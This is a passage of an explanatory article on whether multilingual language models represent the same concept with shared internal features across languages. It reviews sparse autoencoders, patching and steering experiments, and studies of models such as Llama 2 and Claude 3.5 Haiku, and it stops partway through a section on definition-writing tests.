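# Do language models use the same features for the same concept in different languages?

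## What does it mean for languages to share a concept inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text comes next. Most current models can do this in many languages, even when their training text is mostly English. Given the English word "cat" or the French word "chat", such a model can describe the animal in that language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) start with this pair of words and ask whether the model maps both to one internal representation or keeps a separate one for each language.

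In their notation, capitals stand for a concept, so CAT is the meaning that "cat", the French "chat" and the German "Katze" all express. Words and concepts don't match one to one, even within a single language. German also has "Kater" for CAT, and French has "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" for SHOP.

There are reasons to expect a model to use a single representation of a concept across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, point out that a model with one representation of a concept such as the plural can use it in every language, whereas separate representations would each take up parameters. A single representation would also explain why models that learn to follow instructions from English examples alone tend to follow them in other languages too. But a model could in principle answer just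 as well with a separate copy for each language, so researchers have to examine its internal representations to tell which it uses.

### Tokens, directions and features

A model splits its input into tokens, fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The split varies from model to model, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, mention in their introduction for non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the vector step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back:

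h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + F_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

Here h(i, j) is the vector at token i after layer j, and F_j is what layer j computes. A layer can use earlier tokens but not later ones, so the list inside the bracket stops at i. At any depth, the vector is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The same few thousand numbers may contain information about the word, the sentence around it and the language of that sentence. The vector's value at one token and one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, a matrix W_U (the "unembedding") converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

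Researchers mostly look for a concept such as CAT in directions in the space of these vectors, and a direction that stands for one property of the text is called a feature. The single numbers in a vector, which Brinkmann and colleagues call neurons, are poor units of meaning. One that they cite, from a small model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It is active in two languages, but that is no evidence of a shared concept. Elhage and colleagues add a mathematical reason not to trust individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers' matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

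The usual instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations f(x), most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

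f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and f(x) specifies how much of each direction goes into the reconstruction x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises heavy use of features. The weight λ sets the balance between them and can affect whether a feature looks shared. Some SAEs achieve sparsity in other ways. *LangFIR* (2026), which looks for language-specific features, describes a variant that keeps only the K largest activations. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and aimed for 80 or 160 active features at a time. The reconstruction is never exact, so an analysis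 of the features alone misses whatever remains in the error term.

### Reading a model and changing it

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's techniques into those that read a model's activations, which show what it represents, and those that alter them, which show what it uses. The distinction matters here because much of the evidence for shared concepts comes only from reading activations.

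Besides the SAE, the main technique for reading is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020 in a post called *interpreting GPT*. It applies the unembedding step, normally reserved for the last layer, to a layer in the middle:

p = softmax( W_U h(i, j) )

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, which rank the words by how likely they already are at layer j. English words at the top of this ranking for a French prompt might suggest that the model works in English internally, but that conclusion needs other evidence. nostalgebraist cautioned that the activations probably hold information that no ranking of tokens reveals, and Lincroft and colleagues note that a word at the top at layer 10 may drop out of that position after later layers add their outputs.

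Activation patching changes the model's computation. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt S, saves an activation, and writes it over the corresponding activation while the model processes a target prompt T:

h_T(i, j) ← h_S(i′, j)

If we copy an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the source) into a run on "The Colosseum is in" (the target), and the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", then that activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why the choice of source matters. The activations for the Colosseum prompt represent several facts, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the statement concerns a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, while patching from the Italian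 "Il Colosseo è dentro" isolates the language of the prompt and may not affect the components that recall the fact.

Ablation is blunter. It overwrites an activation, or a single feature, with zero or with its average over a dataset:

h ← 0  or  h ← mean(h)

Replacing an activation with zero or with its average lowers performance if the model needed any of the information there, but the drop alone doesn't show which part it needed. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

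Steering adds a chosen direction v, with a strength α, while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

With a negative α, the same operation subtracts the direction. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) describes a version for multilingual models that finds SAE features related to the desired language, decodes them into a vector, and adds that vector to the activations before the model answers. Brinkmann and colleagues instead clamp a feature, which means holding its activation at a fixed value, often well outside the normal range.

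### Two hypotheses and the ground between them

Suppose a researcher has the activation z that a model forms on reading "cat". On the additive hypothesis it is roughly a sum of two parts:

z = z_C + z_L

The part z_C depends only on the concept, and z_L depends only on the language. Dumas and colleagues give a strict version, in which the two parts occupy subspaces at right angles, so a change in one part has no component in the other's subspace. The activation for "chat" is then just CAT plus French, and the activation for "chien" is just DOG plus French.

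On the entangled hypothesis, the model does not represent concept and language separately. It forms a CAT-in-English or a CAT-in-French, and changing the language also changes the representation of the animal. Dumas and colleagues reason that an additive model needs one decoding routine for each output language to translate, whereas an entangled model needs one for every pair of input and output languages. For ten languages, that is 10 routines against 90. But a trained network need not be economical, so Dumas and colleagues tested the hypotheses by patching in a concept's representation averaged over several languages. The results favoured the additive hypothesis.

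Real models could easily fall somewhere between. One way to picture this is a further term,

z = z_C + z_L + z_CL

where z_CL holds whatever belongs to this concept in this language and nowhere else. If z_CL is zero, the additive hypothesis is exactly right. The larger it gets, the less the other two terms explain. Partial sharing of this sort is a matter of degree, and SAE studies usually report it as an overlap between sets of features. Brinkmann and colleagues found overlaps of up to 50% between languages for the features most influential in detecting a grammatical concept.

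Languages can also affect each other in a way that neither hypothesis describes. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. Adding a second language shifted the position of English concepts such as "wedding dress" along a fixed semantic contrast by more than it varied among the English-only models. Different second languages could shift the same concept in opposite directions. This would be surprising if a model stored its English concepts separately from those of other languages. However, the languages also compete for the same parameters, which might produce some shift without any shared concept.

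A model may share a concept across languages at only some layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, and found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in the later layers. The same model could therefore have one CAT feature for two languages in its middle layers and a separate one for each language near the top.

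Languages may share only some concepts inside a model. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so Turkish text contains nothing for a model to align with the French masculine. Brinkmann and colleagues found more overlap for concepts that more languages mark, such as singular and plural. Dumas and colleagues left out words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, and worked with simple concepts, most of which have an everyday word in every language. Evidence from concepts like BOOK and LEMON may not apply to the words they left out.

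### How strong is "shared"?

Researchers use "shared" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is co-activation, meaning that the same feature is active when the model reads "cat" in English and "chat" in French. Researchers can establish this just by measuring activations.

A common direction is a stronger claim, because it requires the step from DOG to CAT to be the same vector in both languages. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use this idea to define a linear concept as one where pairs that differ only in that concept should have roughly parallel differences.

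In the strongest sense, two languages share a concept if the model's representations of it are interchangeable. Researchers can show this only by intervening, replacing the representation the model formed from English with the one it formed from French and finding that the model behaves as before.

A toy example shows the difference between co-activation and interchangeability. Two hypothetical models have activations of just two numbers each. Both translate animal words into German, and both have an SAE feature for CAT whose activation is the first number minus 2, or zero if that would be negative.

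| Word | Additive model | Entangled model | CAT feature in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| dog | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| chat | (3, −1) | (3, −3) | 1 |
| chien | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

The feature activates the same way in both models. It responds equally strongly to "cat" and "chat", and not at all to the English or French word for "dog". A researcher who checked only these activations would report a perfectly shared CAT feature in each model.

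The differences between words distinguish the two models. In the additive model, going from "dog" to "cat" adds (2, 0), and so does going from "chien" to "chat". In the entangled model, the English step is (2, 2) and the French step is (2, −2), so the two are at right angles. Both steps still move 2 along the first axis, which is the only axis the feature measures.

When the models translate into German, a later layer in the additive model outputs "Katze" (cat) if the first number exceeds 2 and "Hund" (dog) if not. Patching the activation of "chat" into the English prompt leaves the first number at 3, so the output is still "Katze". The entangled model uses a different rule for each input language. It adds the two numbers on an English prompt, subtracts the second from the first on a French prompt, and outputs "Katze" if the result exceeds 4. Without patching, it translates every word correctly,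 since "cat" and "chat" both score 6 and "dog" and "chien" both score 2. But patching "chat" into the English prompt gives a score of 3 − 3 = 0, so the model outputs "Hund" even though its CAT feature is fully active. Patching in "chien" also gives 0, so the English rule can't distinguish the two French words.

Successful steering doesn't prove interchangeability either. In the entangled model, adding (3, 0) to "dog" or "chien" raises the score from 2 to 5, which is enough to produce "Katze". One feature would therefore steer both languages even though their representations of CAT aren't interchangeable.

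Interchangeability also depends on which behaviour one measures. Replacing "cat" with "chat" in the additive model flips the second number from 1 to −1, which doesn't affect the German translation. But if the task were to repeat the word, a later layer would have to use that number, and the patched model would write "chat". Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that a patching result on one set of prompts doesn't support claims about the model's behaviour on others.

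### Four things that go by the name of language

The part z_L needs the same care, since "language" can refer to at least four properties of a prompt. Dumas and colleagues used prompts that list five word pairs and then break off, with a last line such as

English: "cloud" - Français: "

The input language here is English and the output language is French, so the right continuation is "nuage". In ordinary conversation the two are the same, so when someone writes in French and the model replies in French, a feature that is active throughout could track either the language the model reads or the language it is about to write. The Italian Colosseum prompt has the same ambiguity, since a model that reads Italian will normally continue in Italian. Translation prompts separate the input language from the output language, which is a large part of their appeal to researchers.

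Languages also differ in script. English and French use the Latin alphabet, Russian uses Cyrillic and Hindi uses Devanagari. A feature that is active on Russian text but not on French text might respond to the Russian language or just to Cyrillic letters. Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic, so a researcher can change the script while keeping the language the same. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) examines concept representations under this kind of change.

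An English request to translate the German word "Katze" into French adds a third language to the prompt. The prompts of Dumas and colleagues contain no such request, so the model has to infer the task from the five examples. An activation late in the prompt may well contain that inferred task, something like "a French word comes next", in addition to any trace of the words themselves. A patch that changes the output language may therefore have transferred a task, so the change does not by itself prove that the model stores each concept with a detachable language label.

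### Why steering depends on the answer

If the additive hypothesis is right, the language and content of a model's output can be changed independently. Replacing the English z_L with the French one should produce the same answer in French, and replacing z_C should make the model talk about something else in the same language.

In practice, researchers estimate a language direction by averaging over many examples. Marinov and colleagues, for instance, average the differences between translated word pairs. In the additive toy model, the shift from English to French is (0, −2) for both animals, so adding it to "cat" gives exactly the activation of "chat". In the entangled model, the shift is (0, −6) for the cat and (0, −2) for the dog, which average to (0, −4). Adding this average as a steering vector gives (3, −1) for "cat" and (1, −3) for "dog". Both words move towards French, but both now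 score 4 under the French rule, so the score no longer differs between the animals.

Findings from real models are less clear-cut. Marinov and colleagues studied eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models and describe the language directions as "largely separable but not independent", with more overlap between related languages. Adding a direction changed the scores of individual tokens but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* examines models that switch to the wrong language partway through a reply. It traces multilingual writing to two processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents the meaning. This roughly matches the additive hypothesis, but the study also found that the two processes interact, so anyone who steers the language of a reply has to check its content as well.

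## Do translations of the same text activate the same features?

Researchers found that models partly align languages well before they had SAEs for language models. They studied encoders such as multilingual BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, represented each sentence by its average activation, computed the mean difference between 5,000 sentences and their translations, and added that difference to each sentence. For English and German, the nearest German vector was then the right translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found that a rotation could roughly align even entirely separate encoders, each trained on a single language.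 Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, subtracted each language's average vector from its sentences, reasoning that the average mostly reflects frequent items such as function words. In multilingual BERT, this raised the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was their translation from 77.6% to 83.8%, averaged over 30 language pairs. A simple classifier could still identify the language of 85% of the vectors, down from 96%. A single average vector per language, which is roughly the z_L of the additive hypothesis, therefore captured only some of the differences between languages.

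### Counting features in common

These studies compared whole vectors. With a dictionary of features, a researcher can instead list the features that are active on an English text and those active on its French translation, and count how many are on both lists. The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two sets of active features. The numerator is the number of features in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them, so the score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

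Suppose 100 features are active on the English text, 90 on the French and 60 on both. The union contains 100 + 90 − 60 = 130 features, so the IoU is 60/130 = 0.46. The French text activates 60% of the English features, but the IoU is lower because the union includes the unshared features of both texts. IoU also can't reach 1 when the sets differ in size, and here the maximum is 90/100 = 0.9.

A score of 0.46 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose an unrelated French text also activates 90 features, and 30 of them are active on the English text, giving an IoU of 30/160 = 0.19. Those 30 features probably have little to do with what either text is about, and might respond to full stops, the start of a paragraph or formal prose. Only the gap between 0.19 and 0.46 is evidence that the model represents the two translations alike.

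An upper reference point would help too, since even two English paraphrases of the same paragraph wouldn't score 1. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for their encoders, using a different measure of similarity. They translated English sentences into French and back, then treated the resulting paraphrases as another language.

IoU also ignores how strongly a feature is active. A feature that is barely active in French counts as much as one at full strength, so many weak activations can change the score.

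### One question in three languages

The most detailed comparison of features across languages comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of 30 million features, to imitate the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. They used it to draw attribution graphs, whose nodes are the features active on one prompt and whose edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then pruned the nodes and edges that contributed little.

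The prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next word had to be something like "large", "grand" or "大". The three graphs had much the same structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while features that respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language promoted the answer in that language. The graphs miss part of the crucial step from small to large, because the antonym features seem to act by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the method treats attention as fixed.

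Lindsey and colleagues call the features for smallness, antonyms and largeness language-independent because the example texts that activate them come from many languages, and because 20 of the 27 features in these groups were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 survived pruning in all three graphs, so the other 10 that were active in every language contributed too little to stay in at least one graph. The figure of 20 out of 27 is not an estimate for the whole model, because the researchers had already picked out these groups as multilingual.

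Interventions provide stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues split the task into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language, and replaced each one while keeping the other two the same. They fixed their labels and groupings of features before measuring any effects, which made it harder to choose groups that happened to work.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers took features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". On each of the three original prompts, they suppressed the antonym features in the middle layers and added the synonym features. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, even though the added features came from English. The features for largeness became weaker, as the graphs predicted. However, the synonym features were set to six times their activation on the English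 prompt, which is far from normal operation. The answer switched at about four times the original activation in all three languages.

To change the operand, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the smallness features on "small", "petit" and "小" with features for heat, again taken from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot", in the right language each time. They chose the features with the most influence on the answer, and many others seemed to respond simply to the words "small" or "hot".

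Researchers prompted a model for the opposite of "small". In the first few layers, at the last token of the prompt, they removed the features that indicate the language of the context and added the equivalent features for another language. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

The additive hypothesis predicts the results of these swaps. They show more than co-activation, because features found in English had the intended effect in French and Chinese, but this can happen even when the languages' full representations aren't interchangeable. The results also come from a favourable sample. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

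English also had an advantage over the other two languages. The multilingual features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, which depended more on additional features specific to one word in one language. English quotation marks worked mostly by double inhibition, suppressing features that would otherwise have suppressed the English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is its default output.

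### From one prompt to whole paragraphs

To find out how far the pattern extends, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each paragraph. For each pair of languages, they then computed the IoU at each layer between translations of the same paragraph and between unrelated paragraphs.

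Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle overlapped much more across languages. This is probably because the outer layers deal with tokens, which differ between languages. The French word "contraire" (opposite), for example, takes up several tokens, and the model has to combine them before the multilingual antonym features become active. In the last layers, the model has to turn a meaning back into the tokens of one language. Pires and colleagues saw something similar in multilingual BERT, where the accuracy of matching translations fell in the last few layers.

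Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed more overlap than a smaller model, with an especially large increase for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model. Anthropic presents this as evidence that sharing increases with scale, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. Each transcoder is also specific to the model it imitates, so some of the difference could come from the two dictionaries. Claude's translations may follow the English wording more closely than French or Chinese writers would, which would raise the overlap in both models.

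Six months later, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to these results and noticed that the IoU between translations increases with the length of the text. This could be a sign of trouble with the measure. The set of features that have been active at least once can only grow as a text goes on, and large sets overlap more by chance. If each of two texts activates a random fraction p of the dictionary, the expected IoU is roughly

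p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

This gives 0.05 when p is 0.1 and 0.33 when p is 0.5, without any shared meaning. Real features don't activate at random, but the direction of the effect is the same. Jermyn and Gurnee worried about weak, spurious activations and about features that track position in the text, which would be active whatever the text was about. The more interesting possibility was that the model forms a fuller representation of the content as it reads, which is more alike across languages.

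They tested this by measuring the IoU between the first sentences of English paragraphs and their French translations, then doing the same for the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so the IoU should be about equal for both if length were responsible, but it was clearly higher overall for the last sentences.

That alone doesn't rule out position as the explanation, since a feature for "late in the text" would be active in both last sentences. Jermyn and Gurnee therefore repeated the comparison with unrelated texts, matching first sentences with first sentences and last with last. Generic late-position features would have made the last sentences overlap more here too, but they overlapped less than the first. So as a text goes on, the model's features become more similar to those for its translation and less similar to those for other texts.

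The result suggests that the representation becomes richer and more specific with context. A last sentence's score therefore depends on the whole paragraph before it, so it doesn't measure how the model represents that sentence alone. For the same reason, scores for a short prompt and a long document aren't directly comparable. The evidence is preliminary. The test covered only English and French, and the Anthropic team asks readers to treat its updates like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting.

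### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues started from particular concepts, such as plural number, masculine gender and past tense, and looked for the features that represent them in two openly available models. Llama-3-8B was trained on text that was more than 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages, including English, Dutch, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese.

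To find the features, Brinkmann and colleagues first trained a separate probe for each concept in each language. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts a label, such as whether a sentence contains a plural. The labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked the grammatical properties of each word. The probes used the residual stream at layer 16, the middle of the model, and the team trained an SAE on the same layer.

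They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected each probe. Activation patching could measure this directly, but it takes a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that covers all features at once:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Here m is the probe's score, a_clean is the feature's activation on a text with the concept, and a_patch is its activation on a similar text without it. The derivative is the slope of the score with respect to the feature's activation, and multiplying it by the change in activation gives the estimated effect. Because the slope at a single point can give a poor estimate, Brinkmann and colleagues combined the slopes at ten points between the two activations.

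For each concept and language, this method keeps the 32 features that most influence a probe, then compares the sets. This is a stricter criterion than selecting every active feature. The highest overlap was about 50%, measured as intersection over union (IoU), so two sets of 32 would share roughly 21 features.

Chance can't explain that, since two random draws of 32 from a dictionary of tens of thousands would rarely share a feature. Overlap between different concepts is a harder test. Two different grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that express both at once, such as the French pronoun "il". Some of the masculine features shared across languages may therefore respond to something broader, like masculine singular pronouns.

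Most of the influential features mattered in only a few languages, and a small number mattered in nearly all of them. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Llama and Aya had largely the same amount of overlap between languages, so Aya's deliberately multilingual training set doesn't seem to have produced much more sharing.

Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated multilingual features to see how much the probes depended on them. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages, a fairly loose criterion. Ablating all such features in Llama reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the top quarter, ranked by number of languages and strength of effect, reduced it to 64%, so this smaller group accounted for most of the loss. Because the ranking included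 strength, it isn't clear how much of that loss came from the features being shared across languages and how much from their having strong effects.

The SAE itself may have favoured shared features, since its training text was mostly English. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the model's original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived, on a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0%. English and French scored about 93%, but Chinese scored 81%. Features specific to Chinese could be part of what the reconstruction missed.

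Their translation experiment used steering instead of ablation. While Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they clamped one multilingual feature for tense, gender or number. They left out gender for Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. To check whether each translation changed accordingly, they fed it back into the unmodified model and applied the probes.

Clamping a single feature often changed the grammar of the translation, for instance from present to past tense, and rarely changed other grammatical properties. For some concepts, though, clamping one feature often failed. The high activations required also sometimes made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Brinkmann and colleagues had to adjust the strength for each concept and each language, which suggests that the same feature doesn't have quite the same effect in every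 language.

### What translations share besides meaning

A baseline of unrelated texts removes the overlap that any two texts would have, including much of what comes from position and ordinary punctuation. It can't remove all the superficial overlap between a text and its translation. If an English paragraph contains a date, a bulleted list, a quotation and the name "Paris", its French translation will probably contain all four, and an unrelated paragraph probably won't. A feature for four-digit numbers would then count towards the overlap between translations without representing anything the paragraph is about.

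In the invented example, 60 features were active in both translations and 30 were active in both unrelated texts. Suppose those 30 are generic features that are also among the 60, and that 10 of the remaining 30 respond to digits, names and layout. That leaves 20 features that might represent shared meaning, a third of the 60. A stricter control would keep the paragraph's numbers, names and format but change its subject.

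Encoders can align languages without such common strings. Wu and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of languages after adding a language prefix to every word in the vocabulary, so that even "DNA" and "Paris" became different tokens in each language. They then trained the encoders further on English examples of several tasks and tested them in French, Russian and Chinese. Average performance was only about one point lower than with an ordinary shared vocabulary on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 2.4 points lower on finding names. Shared parameters mattered far more, as giving each language its own copy of the lower six of the eight layers reduced performance on the sentence task by 22.6 points.

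Pires and colleagues likewise found that multilingual BERT could label parts of speech in Hindi with 91% accuracy after learning the task only from Urdu, which has a different script. When it learned from English and was tested on Japanese, accuracy was 49%, perhaps because the two languages order their words differently. Neither study used feature dictionaries, so their results don't show how much of an IoU score in a model like Claude comes from names and punctuation.

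A feature may also represent the right meaning in both languages without the model using it in both. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed, though only anecdotally, that some features with a strong effect on a probe didn't affect the model's written text similarly. The model might also depend on a feature for its English answer but produce the French one without it, and the IoU would be the same as if the model used the feature for both, because the feature is active in both.

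## Can the concept be changed while the output language stays fixed?

Feature overlap can't show whether a model would work as well with its French representation of a concept as with its English one. Dumas and colleagues tested this by patching activations between translation prompts that differ in concept, input language and output language. If the model represents the concept separately from the output language, some patch should change one without changing the other.

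### Patching the end of the prompt

The first experiments used Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. In the main example, the source prompt lists five German–Italian word pairs and asks for the Italian translation of "Buch" (book). The target prompt lists five French–Chinese pairs and asks for the Chinese translation of "citron" (lemon). Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark, and at that token the model predicts the start of the translation.

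The team saved the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt after a given layer, used it to replace the residual stream at the last token of the target prompt at the same layer, and let the model finish. They did this for every layer, using 200 pairs of prompts. Each run could produce either concept in either output language. To measure which combination the model favoured, they added up the first-token probabilities of all the words that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, lists for a concept.

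| Layer of the patch | Most likely output | Source of the concept | Source of the output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (LEMON in Chinese) | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" (LEMON in Italian) | target prompt | source prompt |
| 17–31 | "libro" (BOOK in Italian) | source prompt | source prompt |

The patch replaces only the last token, so later layers can still read "citron" and the French–Chinese examples. When the team patched at layers 12–16, the model switched to Italian, so the last token of the source prompt already contained the output language. But the model still wrote LEMON, so that token probably didn't contain BOOK yet, and later layers took the concept from "citron". From about layer 17 the token contained both, and the model wrote "libro". Dumas and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 computes the output language before the concept. The title of *Language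 Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes the same order.

In the earliest layers, the last token seems to contain neither the output language nor the concept. Dumas and colleagues checked this with source prompts that paired random concepts in random languages, so there was no output language to infer. Patching from these prompts at layers 0–11 didn't lower the accuracy of the French–Chinese translation, but patching from a prompt with no examples did, starting at layer 4. So by layer 4 the last token of an ordinary prompt contains something useful, which they think is a marker for where the translation goes. Replacing the quotation marks in the random prompts with "@" made little difference at layers 5–11, so the marker doesn't seem to depend on the particular symbol.

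The order is less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The probability of LEMON in Italian peaked lower in these models than in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that they compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

The patches at layers 12–16 changed the language and kept the concept. No patch at the last token produced BOOK in Chinese, which would have changed the concept and kept the language. This is because by the time the last token of the source prompt contains BOOK, it already contains Italian.

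### Patching the word to be translated

Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the word itself to change only the concept. They ran the source prompt as far as "Buch", saved the activations at the last token of that word, and used them to replace the activations at the last token of "citron" in the target prompt. They did this at a chosen layer and every layer after it, because the concept seems to reach the end of the prompt over several layers, roughly 16 to 20.

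With this patch, the model translated BOOK into Chinese with high probability if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. After that layer, information about LEMON had already reached the end of the prompt. So the concept can change while the output language stays fixed.

Dumas and colleagues don't treat this result as evidence for the additive hypothesis, because an entangled model could produce it too. Such a model could detect that the patched activation is BOOK-in-German and apply its German-to-Chinese routine. The result does count against one kind of entanglement, in which the translation rule depends on the input language of the prompt, as in the entangled toy model in the first section. A model like that would have applied its French rule to a German activation and probably given the wrong answer.

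Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, traced how a word's meaning moves from one place in a prompt to another. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. In four models, including Llama 2 7B, they found heads that copy a word like "waxwing" as a unit, even though the model splits it into several tokens. These heads mostly attend to the word's last token, the one Dumas and colleagues patched. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages, the models became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, while verbatim copying suffered much less. The researchers conclude that these heads output language-agnostic word representations.

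### Why average over languages?

Dumas and colleagues needed a patch that would work in an additive model and fail in an entangled one. They averaged the activations for the same concept over several prompts, each with a different input and output language, and patched in the result.

On the additive hypothesis, the activation zᵢ for a concept in language Lᵢ is z_C + z_Lᵢ, so the average over k languages is

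(1/k) Σ zᵢ = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_Lᵢ

The term z_C is the same in every prompt, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The language terms become a mixture that matches no particular language, but this shouldn't matter much, because the model gets the output language from the rest of the target prompt. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the study, predicts that the average should represent the concept at least as clearly as a single prompt does.

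An entangled model has no common z_C for averaging to preserve, so the average of BOOK-in-German, BOOK-in-Russian and BOOK-in-Spanish needn't represent BOOK in any form the model can use. The average also has no single input language, so none of the routines for translating from one particular language to another would apply to it.

In both toy models from the first section, the activations for "cat" and "chat" average to (3, 0). The additive model still outputs "Katze", because the first number exceeds 2. The entangled model outputs "Hund", because adding the second number to the first or subtracting it gives 3, and the model outputs "Katze" only when the result exceeds 4.

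In the main test, the input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The target prompts again asked for a translation from French to Chinese. Patching in the average increased the probability of the right Chinese word compared with patching from a single German–Italian prompt. Dumas and colleagues plot the increase but don't give a number for it. They saw the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

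The increase could have come just from averaging several prompts, which might cancel out traces of the example words. Dumas and colleagues checked this by averaging the activation for "Buch" over five German–Italian prompts with different examples. This didn't increase the probability, so the benefit depends on using different languages. They compare averaging across languages to a majority vote. The model may represent a concept poorly from its word in one language, and the words in the other languages can make up for that.

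But every prompt in this control contained the same German word. If the activation for "Buch" includes something peculiar to that word, such as a second meaning, averaging over examples can't remove it. The control therefore doesn't show what the other languages contribute.

The choice of languages is also flawed. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the output language of the target prompt, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model was supposed to produce. This could have made the Chinese answer easier to find, even if the rest of the average was less useful.

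### From one word to a definition

The translation tests score only the first token of the answer. To see whether the model can use an averaged representation over more than one token, Dumas and colleagues asked it to write definitions. The prompts list words with short definitions, such as "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin" for "apple", and end with a new word. They replaced that word's activations at every layer with average activations for a different concept, taken from prompts in other languages, and let the model write the definition.

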